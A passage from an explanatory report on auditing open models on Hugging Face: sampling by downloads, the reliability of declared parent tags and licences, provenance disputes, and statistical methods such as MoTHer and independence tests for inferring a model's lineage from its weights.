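| Simple random sample | 100 | ± 4.7 | ± 27 |
| 100 draws in proportion to downloads | About 20 | ± 21.6 | ± 3.5 |
| All ten popular models and 10 others | 20 | ± 15.6 | ± 1.6 |
| All ten popular models and 90 others | 100 | ± 5.0 | ± 0.5 |

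The simple random sample gives poor estimates for downloads because it has a 90 percent chance of missing the one popular harmful model, and it greatly overstates that model's importance if it includes it. Stratifying does best overall. With 100 tests, it is nearly as good as a random sample for repositories and far better than any other design for downloads. The invented hub makes stratifying look somewhat better than it would in practice, since real models do not fall neatly into two groups. On a real hub, an auditor could make one stratum for each power of ten in downloads, test everything in the top stratum and sample the rest.

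Sampling in proportion to downloads never selects models with no recorded downloads, so the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator leaves them out of the total, including any whose use the hub fails to count. Adding one to every model's count before drawing the sample gives them a chance of selection. In a stratified sample, these models can have a stratum of their own.

### A margin of error for the top 4,023

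*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) treats a top-k sample as if it were random. The study examined the file formats in which publishers store models. Some formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so an attacker can hide malicious code in a model. Casey and colleagues listed all 555,755 model repositories on the hub on 18 March 2024 and sorted them by downloads over the previous 30 days. Testing all of them would have taken too much computing, so they selected the top 4,023. They wrote that this sample size gave them a 98 percent confidence level with a 2 percent margin of error, but that calculation assumes a random sample.

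The margin of error matches the textbook formula. For a share near 50 percent, the margin at 98 percent confidence is 2.33 × √(0.25 / n), which comes to 1.8 percent for 4,023 repositories. But the formula assumes random sampling. Each random sample would include different repositories, and the formula gives the range within which nearly all the results would fall. Sorting by downloads involves no chance. Anyone who repeated the procedure on the same day would get the same 4,023 repositories, so there is no sampling variation to measure.

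The main error comes from the difference between the top 4,023 repositories and the other 551,732, and no formula based on sample size can bound it. In the invented hub, the top ten gave an estimate of 10 percent, while the true share of repositories was 49.6 percent.

Popular and less popular repositories are also likely to differ in how often they contain unsafe formats. Wu and colleagues found that the number of files in a repository's main folder was among the more important predictors of its popularity. Popular repositories may offer the same model in several formats, some of them unsafe, while obscure ones may contain a single file. Unsafe formats could therefore be less common in obscure repositories, but they could also be more common if the publishers take less care.

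Casey and colleagues found 22,834 model files in the 4,023 repositories, of which 13,466 (59 percent) used unsafe formats. They summarised this as 59 percent of models on Hugging Face, which changes the population from popular repositories to the whole hub and the unit from files to models. Changing the unit would be a problem even with a random sample. A repository contains nearly six model files on average, and files from the same publisher probably tend to share a format, so 22,834 files provide much less information than 22,834 independent observations would.

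The 59 percent that Casey and colleagues found is still a useful result for the most downloaded repositories. People and programs load these most often, so unsafe files in them matter more than unsafe files in repositories that nobody opens. The study covered all 4,023 repositories in that group, so the figure for the group needs no margin of error. To learn about the whole hub without examining more repositories, they could have taken the top 2,000 and drawn the other 2,023 at random from the rest.

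The study did use a random sample to check its detector of malicious models. The detector had led Casey and colleagues to 14 malicious files among 12,973. They then examined 383 randomly chosen models by hand, found nothing malicious, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. But finding no malicious models in a sample of 383 is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to about 8 in 1,000, and the detector had found only about 1 in 1,000. Even if the detector had missed as many as it found, the manual check would probably have turned up none.

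### How well downloads stand in for use

The main argument for using download counts is that no other measure covers as many models. They let Longpre and colleagues follow every model still public on the hub over five years. Longpre and colleagues also considered usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models run by many companies. They rejected these figures because OpenRouter offers a limited range of models to a limited set of users, and because its figures favour models that are hard to reach through other services. Mentions in research papers and links from software projects cover even less of the ecosystem. Longpre and colleagues still describe downloads as a proxy, suited to broad trends and relative popularity rather than exact figures.

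Lambert and Brand go further and write that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Their best evidence is the rise of Chinese models, which overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 among the roughly 1,500 language models they track. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months.

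Downloads and traffic agree for countries but not for individual developers. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek accounted for up to 75.6 percent of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025. Yet DeepSeek had far fewer downloads than Alibaba's Qwen, with 128 million by January 2026 compared with Qwen's 942 million by March. MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, went from nothing to 27.2 percent of traffic within about a month of its release, without a comparable rise in downloads. Large models like these are expensive to run, so most people presumably use them through a service instead of downloading them. The traffic figures are also incomplete, since they include only the ten most used open models each month.

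Auditors need to know how much people use particular models, often small derivatives by unknown makers, and the comparison with OpenRouter provides almost no evidence about those models. A derivative with a few thousand downloads is unlikely to be among the ten most used models on any service. So the strong correlation supports using downloads to compare countries, but only weakly supports using them to weight lantern-7b against another hobbyist's model.

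Likes are no better as a check, because they seem to measure something different from downloads. In Wu and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.36 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). theCUBE Research reports that the top 25 repositories by downloads in 2026 and the top 25 by likes shared only one model. Likes tend to go to major launches, while downloads also reflect software that routinely loads a model.

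Model size distorts the comparison further. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because the smaller model is cheaper to run and developers use it more in automated tests. About 75 percent of the downloads they tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Sampling in proportion to downloads would therefore select mostly small models, although a large uncensored model might be more able to help with something dangerous.

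One way to correct for the advantage small models have in download counts is to compare each model with others of similar size and age. A model's score is its downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest count in its size class at the same age. Among models with 1 to 5 billion weights, the tenth-highest count after 60 days was about 1.5 million, so Qwen3.5-4B, with 6.3 million, scores about 4. An auditor could use these scores to pick the leading models in every size class, but they don't correct for automated traffic to one particular model.

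Lambert and Brand also removed abnormal spikes from the daily counts, but only up to July 2025. From August, they added unfiltered downloads to the filtered total. Some of the later growth may therefore come from spikes that the filter would have removed.

Errors in download counts do less damage when an auditor uses the counts only to choose models. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the number of harmful repositories stays unbiased even if half the downloads come from test software, because the auditor divides each sampled model's result by that model's actual chance of selection. Bad counts only make the estimate less precise. Stratifying by bad counts also leaves the estimate unbiased but less precise, as long as the auditor samples at random within each stratum and weights each stratum by its number of models.

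Weighting the results by downloads offers no such protection. If test software produced 80,000 of the popular harmful model's 90,000 downloads in the invented hub, and none of the other models' downloads, the harmful share of genuine downloads would be 60,000 of 920,000, or 6.5 percent instead of 14 percent. Testing more models would not reveal the mistake.

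## What publishers declare about a model's parent

An auditor has to know which model came from which in order to credit a copy's downloads to the right model, or to test one model in place of its copies. What publishers declare is the easiest evidence to collect. It takes almost no computing and covers hundreds of thousands of models, but it has large gaps and some of it is wrong.

### The base_model tag and the configuration file

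The base_model field can hold one model's identifier or, for a merge, a list of several. The hub uses it to show the parent on the model's page and to let visitors find all models with a given declared parent. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub also infers the type of relation, such as fine-tune or quantized version, unless the publisher sets it in another field, base_model_relation. The hub may therefore have inferred a "quantized" label for a model whose declared parent nobody has verified.

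A parent's name can also appear in config.json, the model's configuration file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rockchatbot, whose configuration file contains the name of Microsoft's chat model DialoGPT-small. Software often fills in the name when someone saves a model, so the file can reveal a parent that the publisher never declared. The hobbyist who made lantern-7b left base_model empty, but the model's configuration file might still identify its parent.

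Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face once asked volunteers to submit missing metadata by hand. Upload dates allow a quick check of what publishers declare, since a parent should normally be older than its derivative. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that this was true of 99.73 percent of more than 400,000 declared links. The roughly 1,100 exceptions would be few enough to inspect. But the check cannot detect a wrongly declared parent that is older than the derivative, and popular base models are older than most of the models whose publishers might wrongly declare them as parents.

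### Family trees from declared parents

To build their family trees, Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of 1.86 million models through the hub's public interface, in lists of up to 1,000 models. They then requested each model card separately. They linked each model to its declared parents and grouped connected models into families. One such family consists of IBM's Granite 3.1 and its 146 derivatives, and each link in it relies on a single publisher's entry.

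Some of these entries affect far more models than others. All 128 later descendants come from two of the fine-tunes made directly from IBM's model. One of the two has many more descendants than the other, so at least 65 models are linked to IBM only through that fine-tune. If its maker had left base_model empty, all of them would have dropped out of the Granite family, even though their own makers had named the right parents.

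Longer chains are more likely to contain an error, and some of the hub's trees reach nearly 40 generations. If 95 percent of entries were correct (an invented figure), a chain of five links would be fully correct 77 percent of the time, but a chain of 40 links only 13 percent.

The trees also separate models that many people would group together. Developers often release each size of a model as its own base model, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to different families.

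### Licences along the tree

Laufer and colleagues also compared each derivative's declared licence with its parent's. The two differed in 14.98 percent of 320,065 links, or about 48,000. They ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of the changes go from a licence earlier in the list to one later in it. Google's Gemma licence comes first, several of Meta's Llama licences follow closely, and permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 come later.

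The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it restricts uses such as sexual chatbots. When a derivative's licence differs from its parent's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such provisions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Much the same pattern could arise if publishers pick a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

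A changed licence is not necessarily a breach. Ajibode and colleagues, who did check compatibility, judged 34.8 percent of the licence patterns they found along chains of models to be incompatible. The most common problem was a change from a non-commercial to a commercial licence. Their figure is not comparable with the 14.98 percent, because a chain can have several links and each is another chance for a conflict. In any case, an auditor cannot rely on a derivative's page to learn what uses the base model's developer prohibited.

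### How many models name a parent

Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30 percent of models name a parent. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for browsing declared parents, gives 37.95 percent, and Ajibode and colleagues found some kind of parent name for 93.46 percent. The figures differ largely because each source counted different things.

| Source | Models covered | What counts as a declaration | Share |
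|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | At least 1.3 million of all kinds, early 2025 | A named parent | Under 30% |
| Librarian Bots | 886,925, undated | Base-model information | 38% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models with a configuration file, January 2025 | Any text in the parent field of the configuration file or card | 93% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | The same 317,133 | A parent that is also in the dataset | About 45% |

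Ajibode and colleagues first accepted any entry in the parent field, even the path of a temporary folder. They then discarded every name that did not match another model in their dataset and kept one parent per model, which left 141,669 usable links. They also state that the hub stores parent links for all models, which is inconsistent with these figures. The Librarian Bots tool comes with no explanation of which models it covers. If it counts only models with a card, the share of all models that declare a parent would be lower, and perhaps close to the share Horwitz and colleagues reported.

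Estimates of how many models have a card conflict more sharply. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04 percent. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60 percent of models have none, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the figure as over 50 percent. Their dataset is smaller, at 1.3 million models, and probably older, since data linked to their earlier paper, *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), end on 11 March 2025.

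The growth of the hub cannot explain the whole gap. If half of the 1.3 million models had cards, and so did all 560,000 models added by the time of the larger snapshot, there would be 1.21 million cards, fewer than the 1,247,149 that Laufer and colleagues counted. Starting from the 60 percent figure makes the shortfall larger. Publishers may have added cards to old models, but a difference in definition or date seems more likely. Laufer and colleagues counted every card, even the shortest, which has 11 characters. Horwitz and colleagues do not define what they counted, and they cite three earlier papers for the 60 percent, so that figure may describe an older and smaller hub.

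A model card may contain little information. On average, a derivative's card is half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". These cards can still help researchers trace lineage, because many software libraries add metadata when they upload a model. A model without a card cannot declare a parent through base_model, because that field is part of the card.

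### Missing, vague, outdated and false declarations

An empty `base_model` field is weak evidence that a publisher is hiding a model's parent, because publishers often leave it empty for innocent reasons. Hugging Face recommends that publishers use the field to link quantized versions to their parents, but does not require it. In the discussion thread *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c, a Hugging Face staff member, asked the publisher bartowski to fill in the field. bartowski agreed and promised to include it from then on.

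Other declarations are too vague to identify a model. One compressed copy of the language model BLOOMZ-560m has "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x" in its configuration file, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. A person can work out the parent from the repository's name, bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, but a program that looks for an exact match cannot. Ajibode and colleagues also had to discard references in which a model listed itself as its own parent.

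A correct declaration can later point to a model that is no longer on the hub. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 parents, of which 1,612 (about 5 percent) no longer existed there. Deleting one repository, runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, which held a popular image generator, broke 3,038 references. Horwitz and colleagues added it back to their graph by hand, though this did not recover the weights.

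False declarations are the hardest to notice, because they look like correct ones. Horwitz and colleagues found models wrongly labelled "quantized" and quantized models without the label. They recommend checking the numerical format of the weights instead of trusting the label. The entry for mrrob5011's apparent re-upload of a Dolphin model, described earlier, lists a false parent because it skips a generation.

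Ajibode and colleagues found no discrepancies between configuration files and model cards when both listed a parent. This is some evidence against typing errors, but not against deception, since the same publisher uploads both files.

### Disputes over where a model came from

Bin Adil and Aamir list three incidents in which outsiders challenged a developer's account of a model. In one, in June 2024, critics showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In another, in September 2024, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. Bin Adil and Aamir do not report a reply from the developers in either case.

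In the most prominent dispute, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei in July 2025 of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the case in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They compared a statistical pattern in the models' weights and found an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a high score does not by itself show that one model came from another.

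Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The accusers' analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it.

A search for wrong tags would not have found the Pangu case, because a developer who claims to have trained a model from scratch declares no parent, and the model starts a new family. All three incidents also involved models that had attracted attention, and each investigation depended on someone with the right skills taking an interest. Nobody is likely to investigate lantern-7b in this way. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the publishers of obscure models conceal a parent.

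### Predicting missing metadata

Ajibode and colleagues tried to fill some of the gaps with a method called SemFin. It predicts a model's task, licence, architecture type, software library and the method used to make it (such as fine-tuning or merging), but not its parent.

They began with 1,048,575 models listed in January 2025. This is exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel worksheet, so the list may have been cut off. They then removed models that weren't language models or that lacked a task label or configuration file. This left the 317,133 models in the table above.

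For each model, Ajibode and colleagues combined the repository's tags with the names of the settings in the configuration file, ignoring the settings' values. The names alone can be informative, since a quantized model usually has settings for quantization. They gave more weight to distinctive terms and trained a separate classifier for each field. Each classifier learns which terms usually accompany which label, so it tends to give a model the same label as similar models. To make the test fairer, they removed any term identical to one of the possible labels.

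They tested the classifiers on 16,579 models held out of the training data. The table compares the results with two methods from Horwitz and colleagues, which copy the most common label among a model's relatives. It shows the better of the two for each field, counting only the models for which that method gave an answer. The methods gave no answer for 7.5 and 16.6 percent of the models.

| Field | SemFin | Better of the two methods based on relatives |
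|---|---|---|
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Method used to make the model | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Architecture type | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The high score for architecture type has little practical value, because every configuration file in the study already listed the type. The score for how a model was made is harder to interpret. Ajibode and colleagues had no independent record of this, so they took the correct answers from keywords in configuration files, tags and names. The classifier used much of the same material, so its accuracy partly reflects how well it reproduces the keyword rules.

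The test models were also unusually well documented, since they had entries for all five fields. Ajibode and colleagues then applied the classifiers to 167,089 models with no known method and 188,976 with no licence, and accuracy on these may well be lower. A missing licence may have no correct answer, because the publisher may never have chosen one. In that case, the classifier can only predict what similar publishers chose, and its prediction doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

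With the predictions added, the number of chains with a known method at each step more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 75.9 percent, but that is the predictions' share of the new total. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 57 percent of these chains, up from 39 percent. For lantern-7b, however, SemFin could at most supply the label "fine-tune", without the name of the model that the hobbyist fine-tuned.

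### How wrong tags distort comparisons

An auditor can find out what derivative makers do to safety training by comparing each derivative's compliance rate with that of its declared parent. Suppose a developer publishes a chat model that answers 5 percent of harmful requests and an earlier version, without safety training, that answers 90 percent. A hundred fine-tunes declare the chat model as their parent, but 20 come from the earlier version. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 5 to 10 percent for the 80 with correct tags and left it at 90 percent for the other 20.

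The true average increase is 4 percentage points. But the hundred fine-tunes have an average compliance rate of 26 percent, so comparing them with the declared parent gives an increase of 21 points. The opposite mistake is just as damaging, because if a fine-tune of the chat model named the earlier version as its parent, fine-tuning would appear to have lowered its compliance rate by 80 points. The two mistakes would cancel out only if they were about equally common, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

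When a tag skips a generation, researchers can attribute a change in behavior to the wrong step. Suppose that the chat model answers 5 percent of harmful requests and 100 repositories are tagged as quantized versions of it, but five of them are copies of an uncensored derivative that answers 95 percent. Even if quantization has no effect on refusals, the average for the 100 repositories is 9.5 percent, and quantization appears to have nearly doubled the compliance rate. The tag on mrrob5011's re-upload could cause this kind of error.

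Comparing a merged model with its parent can mislead even if the tags are correct, because a merge has more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues used only the first-listed parent in one of their analyses, while Ajibode and colleagues kept the most downloaded one. The compliance rate of Konstanta-7B, the merge that Lin and colleagues tested, was 27 points lower than one parent's and 11 points higher than the other's. If only the first-listed parent were used, the order in which the publisher listed the two would determine whether merging seemed to strengthen or weaken the safeguards.

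Missing tags also cause bias if people who remove safeguards are less likely to name a parent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 derivatives are uncensored, and 10 percent of them have a declared parent, compared with 30 percent of the rest. A study of declared links would then include 280 models, of which 10, or 3.6 percent, are uncensored, although the true share is 10 percent. Such a study could also overestimate the share, since many makers of uncensored models advertise which model they altered.

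In the data of Ajibode and colleagues, models that declared a usable parent averaged 4,664 downloads, while those that didn't averaged 3,448. An auditor could find out how much wrong parent tags affect a result by repeating the comparison using only derivatives whose weights confirm the declared parent.

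## Inferring a model's parent from its weights or its outputs

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Models trained from separate random weights are not close in this way, even if they have the same structure. Researchers can therefore compare weights to look for a model's parent without relying on what its publisher declared.

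Most methods solve only one of three problems. Suppose an auditor suspects that lantern-7b, whose maker left the base_model field empty, comes from Mistral-7B. Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether the two models are related. Finding out which one is the parent is harder, because their similarity doesn't show which came first. Drawing the whole family tree is harder still, since lantern-7b also resembles its siblings and grandparents.

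### How MoTHer reconstructs a family tree

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) tried to reconstruct the whole tree of descent among a set of models. Their method, MoTHer, uses only the models' weights and a label for each model's stage of training.

MoTHer first measures how far apart each pair of models is. For fully fine-tuned models u and v, it takes the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between corresponding weight matrices and averages it over the L layers:

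d(u, v) = (1/L) × Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links separating two models.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular kind of adapter, allows a sharper measure. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding another matrix of low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few independent ones, often between 8 and 64. If the maker adds the adapter to the weights, parent and child differ by a matrix of rank r at most. Two siblings made with ranks r₁ and r₂ can differ by a rank of up to r₁ + r₂. For such models, MoTHer uses the highest rank found in any layer as the distance:

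d(u, v) = maxₗ rank(uₗ − vₗ)

With adapters of rank 16, a parent and child would be at most 16 apart, and two siblings at most 32. Abliteration, the weight edit behind many uncensored models, normally adds a rank-one matrix to each matrix it edits. An abliterated model should therefore be very close to its parent by this measure, although Horwitz and colleagues did not test that.

Neither distance shows which model came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a set of numbers contains many extreme values:

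k(u) = Σ E[(uₗ − μₗ)⁴] / (E[(uₗ − μₗ)²])²

The sum runs over layers, E is the average over a layer's weights, and μₗ is their mean. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises while a model trains on broad data and falls while it trains on a narrow task. They suggest this is because broad data require more varied weights. A parent should therefore have higher kurtosis than its ordinary fine-tunes. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction.

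MoTHer then combines distance and direction into one matrix of costs, with an entry for every possible parent i and child j:

M = D + λ(K ⊕ T)

D contains the distances. Kᵢⱼ is 1 if model i has lower kurtosis than model j, and 0 otherwise. Tᵢⱼ is 1 if the step from i to j was broad training, and 0 if it was specialised fine-tuning. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so the penalty λ is added to a link when exactly one of K and T is 1, which happens when kurtosis changes in the wrong direction for that kind of training. Horwitz and colleagues set λ to 0.3 times the average distance, which makes such a link less likely to be chosen but doesn't rule it out. A standard algorithm (Chu–Liu–Edmonds) then finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total distance, including penalties, that gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

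In an example with three models, A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart. Two steps of length 1 produce a gap of √2, or about 1.4, if they move the weights in unrelated directions. The kurtosis values of A, B and C are 9, 7 and 5 respectively, and all the training was specialised fine-tuning. The distances add up to 6.8 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing by n² = 9 and multiplying by 0.3 gives λ ≈ 0.23. The table shows the cost of each possible link.

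| Parent | Child A | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| B | 1.23 | – | 1.00 |
| C | 1.63 | 1.23 | – |

The chain A → B → C has a score of 2.00, compared with 2.23 if B is the parent of both others, 2.40 if A is the parent of both, and about 2.45 for the reversed chain C → B → A. MoTHer therefore returns A → B → C, which has the lowest score.

The distances alone could not have settled this, because three of those four trees use the same two short links. The result depends on kurtosis, so one wrong value can change it. If A's kurtosis were 6 instead of 9, B would become the parent of both A and C. If the researcher wrongly labelled the training as broad, the chain would be reversed, and an uncensored derivative would appear to be the ancestor of the official release.

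### MoTHer's results and assumptions

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on more than 500 models. They made nearly all of these models by fine-tuning public image-recognition models, so they knew the true family trees. They counted a link as correct only if MoTHer matched the right two models and identified which one was the parent.

Each of the four main test sets had 105 models in five trees. MoTHer got every link right for LoRA models with varying ranks, 96 percent for LoRA models with the same rank, and 94 percent for fully fine-tuned models. On the set that mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is the most like a real hub, the paper reports an accuracy of 90 percent for each tree but 83 percent for the set as a whole. Accuracy also fell somewhat with depth, from 85 percent on a three-level tree to 79 percent on a five-level tree of 121 models with the same root.

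Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was the only model family in the MoTHer tests that the researchers had not made themselves. Its model cards document how versions 1.1 to 1.5 are related. MoTHer recovered three of the four links, but it wrongly classified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

To get this result, Horwitz and colleagues had to label the Stable Diffusion versions as products of broad training, since each was more general than its parent. MoTHer cannot infer the training stage from the weights. The researchers argue that people usually know whether a model is a general foundation or a specialised fine-tune. That is true of famous models, but much less so of a repository like lantern-7b, which has no model card.

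MoTHer also assumes that every model has one parent, so its tree omits at least one parent of any merged model. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged the weights of three unrelated base models in pairs and fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents every time by comparing these models with the average weights of each base model's fine-tunes. The parents of merges on a real hub are usually harder to identify, because people mostly merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and those fine-tunes have nearly identical weights.

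All the models in a tree must have the same architecture, so MoTHer treats a model with layers removed as unrelated to the original. Models with the same architecture can also be unrelated, so MoTHer first sorts them into families by distance. In the tests, Horwitz and colleagues supplied the number of families.

Quantizing half the models in a test set to 16 or 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test did not include the 4-bit versions that many people run on laptops.

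### Exact tests of whether two models are related

An auditor who compares two models needs to know how much similarity could arise by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models began from separate random weights. Two models therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs (distillation).

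The test relies on the hidden units in a layer having no natural order. Swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Before training, when the weights are random, every order is equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. A copy of trained model A with its hidden units shuffled is therefore exactly as probable as A itself.

If models A and B started separately, A should be no more similar to B than shuffled copies of A are. The tester makes, say, 99 shuffled copies, measures how similar each one is to B, and finds where the real A ranks among them. If A is more similar to B than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 1 in 100. This p-value is exact because unrelated models would produce such a result 1 percent of the time, whatever data they were trained on. The proof makes assumptions only about how A was trained, so a developer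 can test someone else's model without trusting the person who made it.

Smaller p-values require many more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues devised a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar available unit in B, then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. For independent models, the pairing is a random ordering, and the rank correlation between positions follows a known distribution. For related models, each unit tends to pair with the one in the same position. The tester then combines the p-values from all layers.

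Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The fast test gave these pairs p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the researchers' software could represent at full precision. One of the related models, Llemma, was built from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), over a third as many as Llama 2 had used. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

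Such tiny p-values matter on a large hub because a threshold of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 false links among a million unrelated pairs. The fast test allows a stricter threshold than 1 percent, which is the lowest a test with 99 shuffles can use.

Zhu and colleagues also report an earlier finding that related language models are sometimes further apart in raw distance than unrelated ones. In their own tests, the same distance separated related from unrelated pairs correctly, but only when they used shuffled copies for comparison. MoTHer sorts models into families by raw distance, so its perfect sorting of image models may not carry over to language models.

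The test does not show direction. A small p-value fits a parent and child, two siblings, or more distant relatives equally well.

### Models with reordered hidden units

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can fine-tune it and then shuffle its hidden units. The shuffling doesn't change how the model works, but its weights no longer match the parent's when compared position by position. Hobbyists have little reason to do this, but a company that claims to have trained its own model might.

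Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases. In most current language models, each feed-forward layer has two weight matrices that feed the same hidden units, so anyone who shuffles one must shuffle the other in the same way. The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once for each matrix. If the models are related, the two pairings match, whatever order the units are in.

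This test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values, and its result for every related pair was close to zero. It still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual feed-forward layers with newly trained ones. Because it can compare single layers, it also works on models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B, a relationship that MoTHer's assumptions exclude.

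In August 2026, Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a measure that reordering does not change at all. In a typical layer, one matrix, W_in, carries information into the hidden units and another, W_out, carries it out. Shuffling the units multiplies W_in by a permutation matrix P and W_out by its inverse, Pᵀ. In the product of the two matrices, the shuffle cancels out:

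(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

The product is useful only after a correction. Nearly all language models add each layer's output to its input, and in such models training gives every product a similar component along the diagonal, whether or not the models are related. Thakur and Khoury subtract this component and compare what remains, layer by layer. The score is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models.

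They first tested the score on 45 pairs of small language models they had trained themselves. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a model with 70 percent of its weights removed, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Distilled models scored about 0.002. That is correct for a test of inherited weights, because distilled models don't inherit their teachers' weights even though they can behave much like them.

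Thakur and Khoury then compared Llama 2-7B with ten public models. Two close derivatives, including Meta's own chat version, scored over 0.99. CodeLlama-7B, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The gap is wide, but the formal evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test calls two models related if their score exceeds that of every known unrelated model. With only seven unrelated models, the smallest p-value this rule can guarantee is 1/8.

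Shuffling the hidden units of four public chat models changed their scores by less than one part in ten million, while a simple comparison of weights lost more than 93 percent of its signal. Other attacks may work better. On small test networks, an attack aimed at the score brought it down to the detection threshold with only a 1.5 percent loss in performance, and reliably below the threshold with a 12 percent loss. The score also requires two models of the same depth and width, and like the independence tests, it doesn't show which model was derived from the other.

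### Fingerprints from a small part of the weights

All these methods need both models' weights, which take time to download. modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes and does not require a graphics processor.

The tool first reads the file's header to find where each weight matrix begins. It then fetches 32 short blocks from each matrix it samples. The position of each block depends only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. The resulting fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes and records the spread of the weights in each layer, some small vectors, the sampled weights, and the largest singular values of some matrices. Reordering the hidden units does not change the singular values, so they provide some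 protection against disguise.

The tool compares this fingerprint with those of 37 base models and converts the similarities into a probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or higher. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports "same family, unresolved", which Bin Adil and Aamir describe as suggestive but not conclusive. If it cannot compute one of the signals, it uses the average value for unrelated models, so missing data do not count as evidence of descent.

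Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 derivatives whose parents the publishers had documented outside the base_model field. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They write that no score fell between 0.50 and 0.90, which the 0.66 score contradicts. The samples are small enough that, if the cases are independent, the tool could still miss up to about 21 percent of true parents and wrongly match up to about 3 percent of unrelated pairs, at 95 percent confidence.

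The tool can also read compressed copies in GGUF format. After reading 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of Mistral-7B, it measured a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model. It could therefore link both lantern-7b and its quantized copy to the right base model. It would be harder to distinguish either one from an ordinary copy of that base model, because 4-bit quantization and light fine-tuning change the weights by similar amounts. The tool labelled one real fine-tune, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a quantized copy. This is a serious error in a safety audit, because a quantized copy should refuse the same requests as its parent, but a fine-tune may not.

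### Recovering the recipe of a merge

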